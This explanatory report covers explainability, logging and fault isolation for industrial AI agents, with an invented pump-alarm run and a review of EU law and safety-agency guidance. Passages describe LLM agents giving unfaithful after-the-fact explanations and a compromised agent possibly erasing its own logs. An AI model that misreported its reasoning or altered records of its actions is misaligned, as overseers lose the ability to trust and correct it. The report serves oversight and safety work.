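# Explainability and Failure Isolation Requirements for AI Agents in Industry

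## Industrial agents, their records and their faults

An AI agent is software built around an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reacting to the results. In a refinery or water utility, those tools may include a sensor database, a library of equipment manuals, or the control system that sets the flow through a pump. Explainability means that people can find out why an agent took one action rather than another. Failure isolation means that when a run goes wrong, they can find the part at fault and keep the damage from spreading.

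Explainability and failure isolation matter more in a plant than in an office because the agent works on or near operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, lists poor explainability among known risks. When staff cannot follow a model's decisions, they struggle to diagnose its errors or audit the system, and the plant takes longer to recover.

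### What agents do in a plant

Maintenance planning is the least risky use. Engineers keep tables, called failure modes and effects analyses, that link each way a machine can break to the sensor readings it would produce. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) describes LLM assistants that use an abnormal sensor reading to identify the possible failure modes, the machine concerned and the maintenance it needs. A wrong answer can mislead the technician, but a person still has to act on it before it affects the machine.

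Agents for alarm triage come closer to live operation. Process plants couple their flows of energy and material so tightly that a small disturbance can spread across several subsystems and set off alarms faster than operators can deal with them. *From Detection to Action* (2026) gives these alarm floods as one reason to want agents that plan corrective actions. Vendors have begun to sell agents for such work. ControlRooms, a Texas company, launched a system of four agents in September 2026. The first looks for anomalies across thousands of instruments before conventional alarms go off, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. Honeywell's Experion Cognition recommends actions and makes some decisions automatically. The company demonstrated it live at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, according to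 Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). Both accounts are company announcements, so while Honeywell's is decent evidence that agents have reached a working control room, it is weak evidence of how well they do there.

Operators also get advice from AI systems that are not agents. One example is COMPAS, which Evonik reported on in November 2026 and uses at its Marl and Antwerp sites. Evonik's engineers simulated more than a million operating states and trained models to reproduce the results almost instantly. The software now uses current data to recommend an efficient way of running the plant, and the operator decides what to do. Steam consumption per unit of product fell by around 6% in the first applications. COMPAS is not an agent because it only makes a recommendation, whereas an agent would go on to look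 something up, act, read the result and act again.

The most ambitious use is to let an agent propose setpoints, the target values that ordinary controllers then hold. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) places the agent one level above the controllers, which still run each loop. The agent adds broader judgement about what to aim for. For example, if a reactor's cooling is already at full capacity, a lower temperature target is a valid number that the plant cannot reach, and the better proposal is to cut throughput. In an experiment cited in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, an LLM did much better at tuning a water tank's controller than at controlling the tank itself, which supports this division of labour.

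All of this is young. In a survey of October 2026, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, describe current applications as early-stage and often dependent on predefined workflows. They rank industrial agents in five levels:

1. assistants that retrieve documents and draft reports on instruction
2. agents that complete a well-defined task within set bounds
3. agents with expertise in a whole scenario, such as diagnosing a complex machine
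4. agents that coordinate several processes
5. agents that improve their own skills from experience

Even at the third level, people generally still confirm safety-critical operations.

### Where agents sit

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computer systems with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the machinery up to the business offices. CISA and ASD's ACSC sort the uses of AI by these levels.

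| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supplying data to train models or reveal deviations |
| 1: Local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection |
| 2: Local supervisory | Control systems for one process or line, operators' screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
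| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, historians (databases of past readings) | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5: Enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Agents and LLMs for workflows, analysis of plant data |

The agencies find predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Newer systems also operate at lower levels. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents a prototype in which "operator" agents issue commands to production equipment. When CISA (2026) announced separate guidance on agents that May, it observed that organisations increasingly build them into mission-critical environments. Level 2 includes control rooms and most setpoints, so an agent that can write to it can turn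 a mistake into a physical event without human action.

### A run and its records

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write one run of an agent as a trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t is the action it takes (including any tool call), and o_t is the resulting observation. For an LLM agent, much of the state that engineers can record is text, namely the instructions, the task and the results so far. The older kind of AI system computes one output from one input, y = f(x), and its users want to know which features of x mattered. For an agent, success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory. A false observation o₁ enters the state s₂ and can stay in every later state until something corrects it. Investigators therefore ask why the agent chose a particular tool, or why it carried a wrong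 value forward for three steps without detecting the error.

People who want to answer such questions work from three kinds of material, which everyday speech tends to run together.

A log is a time-stamped record of events, made automatically. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, notes in its *Observability primer* that a log entry need not belong to any particular request and usually lacks context, such as what called the code that wrote it.

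A trace shows how the operations in a request are linked. It consists of spans, each of which records the name, timing and other details of one operation. The first span, called the root span, covers the whole request, and every other span has a parent. For an agent, the root span can cover the whole run, with a span beneath it for each call to the model or to a tool. OpenTelemetry has begun to standardise these spans in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

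An explanation is an account of why the agent took one action rather than another. Logs and traces record events, such as tool calls, and can be incomplete or mistaken. An explanation is a claim about cause, so it can be false even when every recorded event is correct. LLM agents readily produce explanations, either as reasoning written before an action or as a justification written after it. Chaduvula and colleagues caution that these accounts are self-reports and can differ from what actually drove the behaviour, especially when tool results, stored memory or retrieved documents dominate the later decisions. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names the real factors, and researchers can test it by experiment.

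### Faults, failures and two meanings of isolation

Computer scientists distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The cause is adjudged in that somebody has to decide where the search for causes stops. A fault can lie dormant for years before it produces an error, and many errors never show outside the system.

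Control engineers define faults and failures a little differently. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable condition, and uses "failure" only for a permanent loss of a required function. By that standard, an agent that wrongly closes one alarm has not failed, because it may handle the next one properly. The computing sense fits agents better because investigators usually have to deal with a single bad run. From here on, "fault" means the defect in a part, and "failure" means the system's visible departure from what it should do.

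The fault may be in the model, a sensor, a document, a tool or the handover between two agents. LLMs, for example, can make up component names, propose infeasible actions or ignore an actuator's limits (Vyas et al.).

"Isolation" causes more trouble because the two professions use "fault isolation" to mean different things. For IFAC, it means determining the kind and location of a fault and when it was detected, and it follows detection. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, defines it as physically or logically excluding the faulty component from further service, and treats finding that component as a separate step called diagnosis. A plant manager who asks a supplier for "failure isolation" could therefore receive either a diagnostic report or a switch that disables the faulty component. From here on, fault isolation means finding out which part is at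 fault after a failure is detected. Fault containment means keeping a fault in one part from spreading to others, for example by taking the faulty part out of service.

How well a system contains faults depends heavily on its layout, as aviation shows. According to Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, traditional aircraft ran the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management on separate computers that exchanged little beyond sensor and control data, so a fault in one function could not easily reach another. Putting several functions on one shared computer weakens that separation. A plant agent resembles the shared computer because the same software may read alarms, search documents and change setpoints. In a group of agents, faults can also spread from one agent to another. In the prototype from *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous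 Systems*, a manager agent assigns work by writing to an event log that the other agents read, so a mistaken entry could prompt another agent to act.

### A pump alarm in five steps

The following run is invented. An agent looks after a pump in a process plant, with permission to close alarms and change the flow setpoint. The right-hand column contains facts the agent does not have.

| Step | Action | Observation | The true situation |
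|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a₀, o₀) | Takes up a pump alarm | Alarm details | The alarm is justified |
| 2 (a₁, o₁) | Reads the vibration sensor | 5.0 mm/s | The value is frozen; the pump is vibrating at 6.0 mm/s |
| 3 (a₂, o₂) | Retrieves the manual | Limit of 7.1 mm/s | The manual is for an older model; the right limit is 4.5 mm/s |
| 4 (a₃, o₃) | Closes the alarm as "within limits" | Alarm closed | Vibration is well over the limit |
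| 5 (a₄, o₄) | Raises the flow setpoint from 80% to 95% | Setpoint accepted | The pump trips (its protection stops it) 40 minutes later |

Of the two faults here, one in a level 0 sensor and one in the way the agent finds documents, only the second could have produced the wrong verdict by itself. The sensor fault put an error into the agent's state, but with the right manual, the frozen reading of 5.0 would still have exceeded the limit of 4.5, and the alarm should have stayed open. If the sensor had worked and the agent had still used the wrong manual, the reading of 6.0 would have passed as below 7.1.

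Which event counts as the failure depends on whether the system is taken to be the agent, which wrongly closed the alarm at step 4, or the plant, which lost the pump. Fault isolation would mean identifying the frozen sensor and the wrong manual as the faults. Fault containment would have meant preventing either one from affecting the flow through the pump.

Suppose first that the investigators have only a bare log. It contains a vibration reading of 5.0, a document retrieval, a closed alarm and a setpoint change at 09:14. The pump's protection system separately recorded a trip at 09:54. These records establish the order of events and that the agent, not an operator, raised the flow. But the agent may have been handling a dozen other alarms that morning, and their entries would be mixed in with these. Nothing in the log links the retrieved document to this pump, and the log may not include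 the limit the agent found in that document.

A linked trace removes that uncertainty. Its spans place the reading of 5.0 and the limit of 7.1 in the same run as the closure, and they identify the manual. Anyone who knows which pump is installed can now spot the mismatch, although the trace does not flag it. The frozen sensor is harder to catch because the trace accurately records what the agent received, and 5.0 does not look unusual. The links between spans show that the limit of 7.1 was available when the agent closed the alarm, but not that the model relied on it. The trace does not cover the trip because the run ended when the control system accepted the new setpoint. More flow through a pump that was already vibrating too hard is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the trip.

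The agent's own explanation might read, "Vibration of 5.0 mm/s is below the manual's limit of 7.1 mm/s, so the alarm is within limits." Of the three, only this one gives a reason, and it directs investigators to the two numbers worth checking. It can mislead them in two ways. The arithmetic is right but both numbers are wrong for this pump, so the explanation could accurately report how the agent decided and still give a false picture of the plant. Or the model may not have used the comparison at all. It may have closed the alarm because nearly all similar alarms in its records ended that way, and then written a sentence to fit the outcome. The wording would be the same in either case. The explanation also covers only step 4 and leaves out why the agent then raised the flow, which may have destroyed the pump.

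## What laws, standards and safety agencies require

After a failure like the pump trip, a company may have to account for its agent's behavior to an authority as well as to its own engineers. European law mainly requires records of events. Fewer of its provisions require explanations or containment, and most of its duties on industrial AI start only in 2027 or 2028. Voluntary guidance from cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia and five other countries already recommends all three.

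### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. An industrial agent can fall into this category under either Annex III or Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure in point 2. According to *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, point 2 covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on lifts and pressure equipment. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product before sale, and the system is either that product or a safety component of it.

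The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. A waterworks that builds an agent for its own control room is both provider and deployer.

The high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, as ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* records, and took effect three days later.

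A system already on the market by its date comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear how long an agent could stay exempt under this rule, because suppliers replace the model inside an agent far more often than a plant replaces a pump, and a new model could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, which may matter to publicly run utilities.

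The classification of most plant agents depends on the term "safety component", which the European Parliament and Council narrowed. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify. A second test overrides this exclusion, making any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety a safety component, whatever its provider calls it. Without that test, the exclusion would exempt nearly every agent described so far, from maintenance planners to setpoint optimisers.

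The pump agent could fail the first test and meet the second. Its provider might sell it to reduce alarm workload and raise throughput, neither of which is a safety purpose. Whether its malfunction endangers anyone depends on the plant. A malfunction is more dangerous if the pump cools a reactor than if it circulates water for an office heating system. The agent's classification also depends on the industry. Annex III covers the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but not chemicals or refining, so the same agent could be high-risk at a waterworks and outside Annex III at a refinery.

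Under the second test, a provider could also argue that the agent's malfunction endangers nobody because an independent trip will always stop the pump before anyone gets hurt. If regulators accept that argument, good containment would exempt the agent from the logging rules, and the plant would lose a legal reason to keep the records it needs for fault isolation.

### Records, oversight and a narrow right to an explanation

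*Article 12* contains the Act's central rule on records. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, and its logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the product after sale
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

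The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include details such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. It does not specify whether a plant agent's log must contain prompts, tool results or retrieved documents.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control. Article 19 requires providers to keep them for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, unless other law provides otherwise. If a vendor hosts the agent and the plant hosts the historian, the record of the pump run is split between them, and neither article requires anyone to combine the two parts. Six months may also be too short for maintenance work, because an agent that wrongly cancels an inspection in March may not cause a breakdown until the following spring. Both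 articles call for a longer period where the system's intended purpose warrants it.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. But the article does not require a reason for each action. A provider could comply by documenting clearly what an alarm verdict means and when to distrust it, even if the operator still had to guess why the agent closed a particular alarm.

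Article 14 requires human oversight, including a form of containment. The people who oversee a system must be able to detect anomalies, override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Deployers must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, Article 26 requires them to suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority. They must also report serious incidents immediately.

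These measures depend on someone noticing a problem. In the pump run, the trip came 40 minutes after the setpoint change. An operator could have restored the old flow in that time, but the agent had closed the only alarm that would have drawn attention to the pump. A weaker provision in Article 15, which does not depend on vigilance, also allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

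*Article 86* of the Act (European Commission) gives people an explicit right to an explanation when they are affected by a decision that a deployer made based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

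The right to an explanation covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it excludes Annex I products. It also excludes point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure, so it will not help anyone find out why an agent at a power or water utility shut a valve. It could still apply in a factory under the Annex III entry on employment, for example if a maintenance agent assigned night shifts according to workers' past behaviour. Even then, the deployer could satisfy it by describing the system's role in the decision, without identifying what inside the model produced the output.

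The right to an explanation in *Article 86* of the EU AI Act formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply to Annex III only from 2 December 2027, so in practice the right covers few decisions before then.

A plant that substantially modifies an agent it bought can become the agent's provider and take on all of a provider's duties. In return, the European Parliament and Council have strengthened the plant's right to information and access from the original supplier. Where relevant, the supplier must provide adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. The list of known failure modes is the Act's most direct help with fault isolation because it gives investigators somewhere to start.

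### What a conforming log would contain

Article 12 leaves the detail to technical standards. These are voluntary, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Neither of the two logging standards is final.

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, submitted its draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), which is tied to the AI Act, for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. The framework relies in part on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging* (2025). Voting on that draft closed on 10 February 2026, and CEN plans to publish the European edition in June 2027. If both publication dates hold, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply the finished standards before their duties begin.

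CEN defines an event as a change of state or circumstances. The examples suit a plant well:

- changes in sensor readings, switch positions or alarm states
- changes in the AI system's performance, accuracy or use of computing resources
- changes in security status
- changes in data storage, quality or integrity

CEN's wider definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not occur. When the pump's vibration reading froze at 5.0 mm/s, a logger that records only new values would have recorded nothing further. Under CEN's definition, the missing variation could be logged, provided that someone has specified how much a healthy sensor's reading should vary.

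The draft groups the events to log by purpose: analysing hazardous situations, detecting potential substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, and supporting the deployer. The provider decides how much traceability the system needs, using a table that links the characteristics of a hazardous situation to extra requirements. For example, if the harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that the logs last until people can identify and attribute it. If the damage develops slowly, that could take much longer than the six months in the Act.

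Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts as "harm" here only when it can lead to injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. A pump failure that stops production for a week but threatens nobody does not count, so a plant that wants good records of such failures will have to ask for them in its contract.

ISO/IEC describe the circumstances that should trigger a log entry. Some arise in operation, such as a software error, an unusual input or a user's request. Automated monitoring may detect others, such as an attack, an input outside the system's domain or model drift, a gradual loss of fit between the model and its task. Human intervention is also a trigger. The log can include communication between the system and its components, and the system's use of stored or external data. For an agent, those two items would cover tool calls and retrieved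 documents, including the pump manual.

The draft also requires logging functions to make it possible to trace connections between events where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. This resembles the linked trace described earlier, but the three conditions give providers considerable room to do less. Providers must explain and justify their criteria for choosing which events to log, and specify what happens if, for example, the log's memory fills up. ISO/IEC concede that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is a problem for accident investigation, because developers may discover that the log lacks a necessary field only after the first serious failure.

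The purpose of this recording is traceability, which CEN defines under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if a provider or an authority can use it to verify that the system operated in line with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Recital 71 of the Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also links records and technical documentation to assessing compliance and monitoring products after sale.

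Verifying conformity does not necessarily reveal the cause of a failure. Suppose the provider sold the pump agent to triage alarms and set the flow between 60% and 100%. On the morning of the trip, the agent ran the approved version, closed an alarm and set the flow to 95%. The logs could confirm all of this, and the agent would pass the check even if nobody had discovered the frozen sensor or the wrong manual. The check would cover the manual only if the provider had specified that the agent must use documents for the installed model.

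A log that meets the legal requirements can also help an investigator, but a provider who designs the log around those requirements has no strong reason to store the text of a retrieved manual or the exact input to each model call. Section 4 describes how engineers build records that include this information.

Some researchers doubt that event logs are enough even to show conformity. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors fall short when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective oversight. No authority has to accept this argument about what the law needs, but the pump run illustrates the gap. A complete log of the agent's actions might not show whether any operator was supposed to review the closed alarm.

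### Machinery follows its own path

AI in machinery was originally going to be covered by both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230). To reduce the overlap, the European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

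The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on records, transparency, human oversight, robustness, log retention (Article 19), quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Manufacturers will therefore have duties much like those of an AI provider. The list does not include Article 26, so unless the Commission goes further, a factory that uses the machine will have no matching duty under these rules to keep logs for six months or to suspend a system that presents a risk.

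Products that remain in Section A, such as pressure equipment, may not have to meet every AI Act duty in full. The Commission can limit individual duties, including record-keeping, where the product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the deadline as 2028, which does not match the adopted text.

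The Machinery Regulation has recording rules of its own, and they start much sooner, on 20 January 2027. Its Annex III sets out three that matter here:

- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration.
- A tracing log must cover such interventions and each version of safety software uploaded after sale, and must remain available for five years after the upload.
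- Where a control system has wholly or partly "self-evolving" behaviour, the machine must allow the recording of data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems. Those data must last for one year after collection.

Under the regulation, the tracing log and the "data on safety-related decisions" can be used only to demonstrate the machine's conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the safety system met the requirements, but does not have to explain why the system took one action rather than another. It is also debatable whether the term "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before installation, as most LLMs do.

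These records would help if someone had uploaded a faulty version of the pump's trip software. They would probably not show what went wrong in the example, because the agent was not part of the pump's safety system and nobody had altered its software.

The regulation has firmer requirements for containment. Faults in a control system's hardware or software, or errors in its logic, must not lead to hazardous situations. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A manufacturer can meet these requirements without anyone understanding the model's decisions, provided the limits around the model work.

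### What the safety agencies ask for

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the first section drew on, comes from nine agencies in seven countries. It is strictest about safety functions, such as an emergency trip, which bring equipment to a safe state. It advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can produce plausible but false information and may not be reliable enough for critical decisions. That advice would allow an LLM agent to propose a new flow rate but would keep it out of the logic that trips the pump.

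CISA and its partners advise operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and of other components that rely on them. The log should identify the AI separately from human users and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell who or what changed a setpoint. The agencies want these records for "compliance and forensic analysis". CEN's definition of traceability does not include forensic analysis.

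The agencies are more cautious about explanation, even though they count poor explainability among the risks that slow a plant's recovery. They advise operators to request clear documentation of how a system reaches its decisions and to explore interpretable models where possible. But they regard it as an open question whether current explainability techniques are adequate for OT.

That doubt gives their advice on containment more weight. Plants should:

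- send data out of the OT network to the AI, without giving the AI persistent access to the network
- set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual control
- plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, and add its new failure states to existing safety and incident procedures
- negotiate the power to disable AI features in vendors' products

The agencies also recommend a human in the loop wherever AI actively controls equipment. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, which is a reason to combine human approval with automatic limits.

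Six agencies from five of those countries followed in May 2026 with guidance on agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from ASD's ACSC, recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. A plant should begin with clearly defined tasks and extend an agent's autonomy in stages, with the option of withdrawing that autonomy after failures. A strict reading would exclude the control-room products that already make some decisions automatically, at least until operators have evidence that those decisions are low-risk. The guidance is mainly about IT environments and refers readers to the 2025 principles for governance in OT, so a plant with an agent near its controls needs to read the two together.

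The guidance on agents explains more fully why failures are hard to trace. An agent may start secondary tasks, create sub-agents or pass work down a long chain, and operators may not see all of it. The same prompt can lead to different actions at different times, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure. When several agents plan, retrieve and execute, each has access to only a small part of the task, and their logs may be fragmented. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of agents that wrongly approve a payment, where no single log shows which component or design choice was responsible.

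The agencies recommend that operators monitor an agent's tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions as well as its inputs and outputs, and record what information it retrieved. They also recommend a unified audit log that covers exchanges between agents. But they acknowledge that such logs can become huge, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful signals harder to find. They suggest storage-efficient logging but do not specify what a plant can safely discard.

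Two of their recommendations are that agents run in enclaves without write access to the logs, and that any request to delete logs wait for human approval. These measures would prevent a faulty or compromised agent from erasing the record of its own actions. They would also rule out, or at least complicate, designs in which agents coordinate by writing to a shared event log, unless the plant keeps a separate copy that the agents cannot alter.

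Besides records, the agencies want developers to use interpretability tools to make the reasoning behind an agent's decisions observable, and they want agents to indicate where key parts of a response came from. In the pump run, a reference to the manual's model number would have given the operator a chance to spot the mismatch. The agencies also want operators to check an agent's stated intentions against its observed behaviour.

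To contain failures, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend narrow privileges, separate domains for high-risk agents, and defaults that make an agent stop and escalate when it is uncertain. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Versioning and rollback should let operators restore known good behaviour.

For investigations they recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method that looks for causes in the interactions between people, software and equipment. In the pump case, investigators using CAST would examine not only the agent's mistaken verdict but also why the document library supplied a manual for the wrong model, why nothing detected the frozen sensor, and why the agent could raise the flow immediately after closing an alarm. Of the requirements considered here, this recommendation comes closest to requiring full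 fault isolation, but no plant is obliged to follow it.

### Medicines and aviation

Regulators in two industries have gone beyond logging and set out what an explanation should contain. Both sets of requirements began as drafts or guidance, so they are mainly useful here as examples of what a stricter rule might look like.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, a proposed addition on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines. In critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that no longer learn in use and always give the same output for the same input. During testing, the manufacturer must record which features of the data contributed to a decision, such as the rejection of a vial. Where applicable, the manufacturer should use methods such as SHAP, which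 estimates how much each input feature contributed to an output, or heat maps that highlight the important parts of an image. Staff then review whether those features were appropriate before approving the test results.

This catches faults that accuracy tests miss. For example, a model might correctly reject cracked vials in every test only because the cracked ones all happened to be photographed under a different lamp. A heat map would show that it was responding to the light. The draft also calls for recording the model's confidence, where applicable, and suggests an "undecided" outcome when confidence is very low.

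The method is hard to apply to an agent because its failure may develop over several steps. The draft avoids this problem by excluding generative AI and LLMs from critical applications. In less critical ones, a qualified person must take responsibility for checking that their output is suitable. The strictest explanation rule in this group therefore applies to simpler models, while the draft relies on containment for LLM agents.

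In March 2024, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. The paper defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with appropriate detail and timing, on how an application produces its results.

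EASA's objectives differ by audience. A pilot or air traffic controller needs a clear explanation during operation, early enough to judge whether the system's output is appropriate. Too much detail could be as unhelpful as too little. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need other information, often after the event. For them, the company seeking approval must provide the means to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. Requiring enough data to explain what happened is more demanding than CEN's test of conformity, and a plant could adapt this requirement for its own contracts.

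The concept paper is guidance. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first formal proposal for AI trustworthiness in aviation. The AI Act will also influence the eventual rules, because it requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when adopting aviation rules on AI safety components.

### The requirements side by side

| Instrument | What it demands | Who must comply | From when |
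|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Record | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Interpretable output; containment through human override and stop | Providers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Record; containment through suspension | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
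| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation, except for critical infrastructure | Deployers of Annex III systems | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice 2 December 2027 |
| Logging standards from CEN and ISO/IEC | Record | Mainly providers; voluntary | Publication planned for May and June 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Record; containment | Manufacturers | 20 January 2027; AI additions by 2 August 2028 |
| OT principles from CISA and partners | Record, explanation and containment | Operators of critical infrastructure; voluntary | Available since December 2025 |
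| Agent guidance from ASD's ACSC and partners | Record, explanation and containment | Developers, vendors and operators; voluntary | Available since May 2026 |
| Annex 22 (July 2025 draft) | Record and explanation; LLMs kept out of critical uses | Medicine manufacturers | No start date in the draft |
| EASA concept paper | Record and explanation | Applicants for approval of aviation AI; guidance | Available since March 2024 |

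## What engineers and operators ask for

When an automated system goes wrong, engineers and operators mostly want to know where its output came from, which part to check and what to do next. The law guarantees them little of this. The evidence on what they want comes mainly from small interview studies, most of them about design software or prediction models rather than agents that act on a plant.

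### Links back to the source

For *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025), Shah, Hussein and colleagues interviewed ten requirements engineers, who establish what a system must do before anyone builds it. The engineers worked in safety-critical fields including aerospace, cars, medical devices, energy, telecoms and industrial automation. Seven were using AI tools and three had stopped. The interviews lasted 90 to 120 minutes and covered the engineers' backgrounds, how they used the tools, the problems that unexplained output caused and the features they wanted.

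The tools in the study turn written requirements into design artefacts, such as a diagram of the messages between a car's brakes and its central controller, and do not run plants. Engineers can catch a bad diagram in review, weeks before anything physical depends on it, but they may have only minutes to respond when an agent changes a setpoint. The study is therefore better evidence of what reviewers need than of what operators need in an emergency.

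Nine of the ten complained that the tools' output was opaque. One described a diagram that silently left out interactions between the brakes and the controller. Another said a tool for medical software had assumed a default delay before escalating an alert. They most wanted automatic source tracing, which would let an engineer click on part of a diagram and see the requirement behind it. One thought this could save days or even weeks of work. For the pump agent, the equivalent would be a link from "within limits" to the page and edition of the manual. Pathologists who assess drug safety made a similar request at a roundtable described in *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology* (2026), after some had encountered AI tools that invented references.

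Source links do not reveal omissions, because if a tool leaves out a requirement, the diagram has nothing to click on. Several of the engineers addressed this with a traceability matrix, a table that pairs requirements with parts of the diagram and makes unpaired requirements easy to see. The pump agent made an omission of this kind when it failed to check that the manual matched the installed pump. A link would have shown which manual the agent used, but engineers would have needed a list of expected checks to see that one was missing.

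### Review and certification

Checking the output used up much of the time the tools were meant to save. A telecoms engineer told Shah and colleagues that a design phase planned for two weeks took nearly six because of manual validation. An engineer in industrial automation said checking took longer than doing the work by hand.

The study attributes these delays to the lack of explanations, which is only partly convincing. Sometimes the tool was simply wrong. For instance, it mistook a power grid's "load balancer", which redistributes electrical load, for a device that manages network traffic. An explanation might have exposed that mistake sooner, but engineers would still have to check the output of a tool that makes such mistakes. The reports of delays also rely on memory, and nobody compared them with the delays from a tool that gave explanations.

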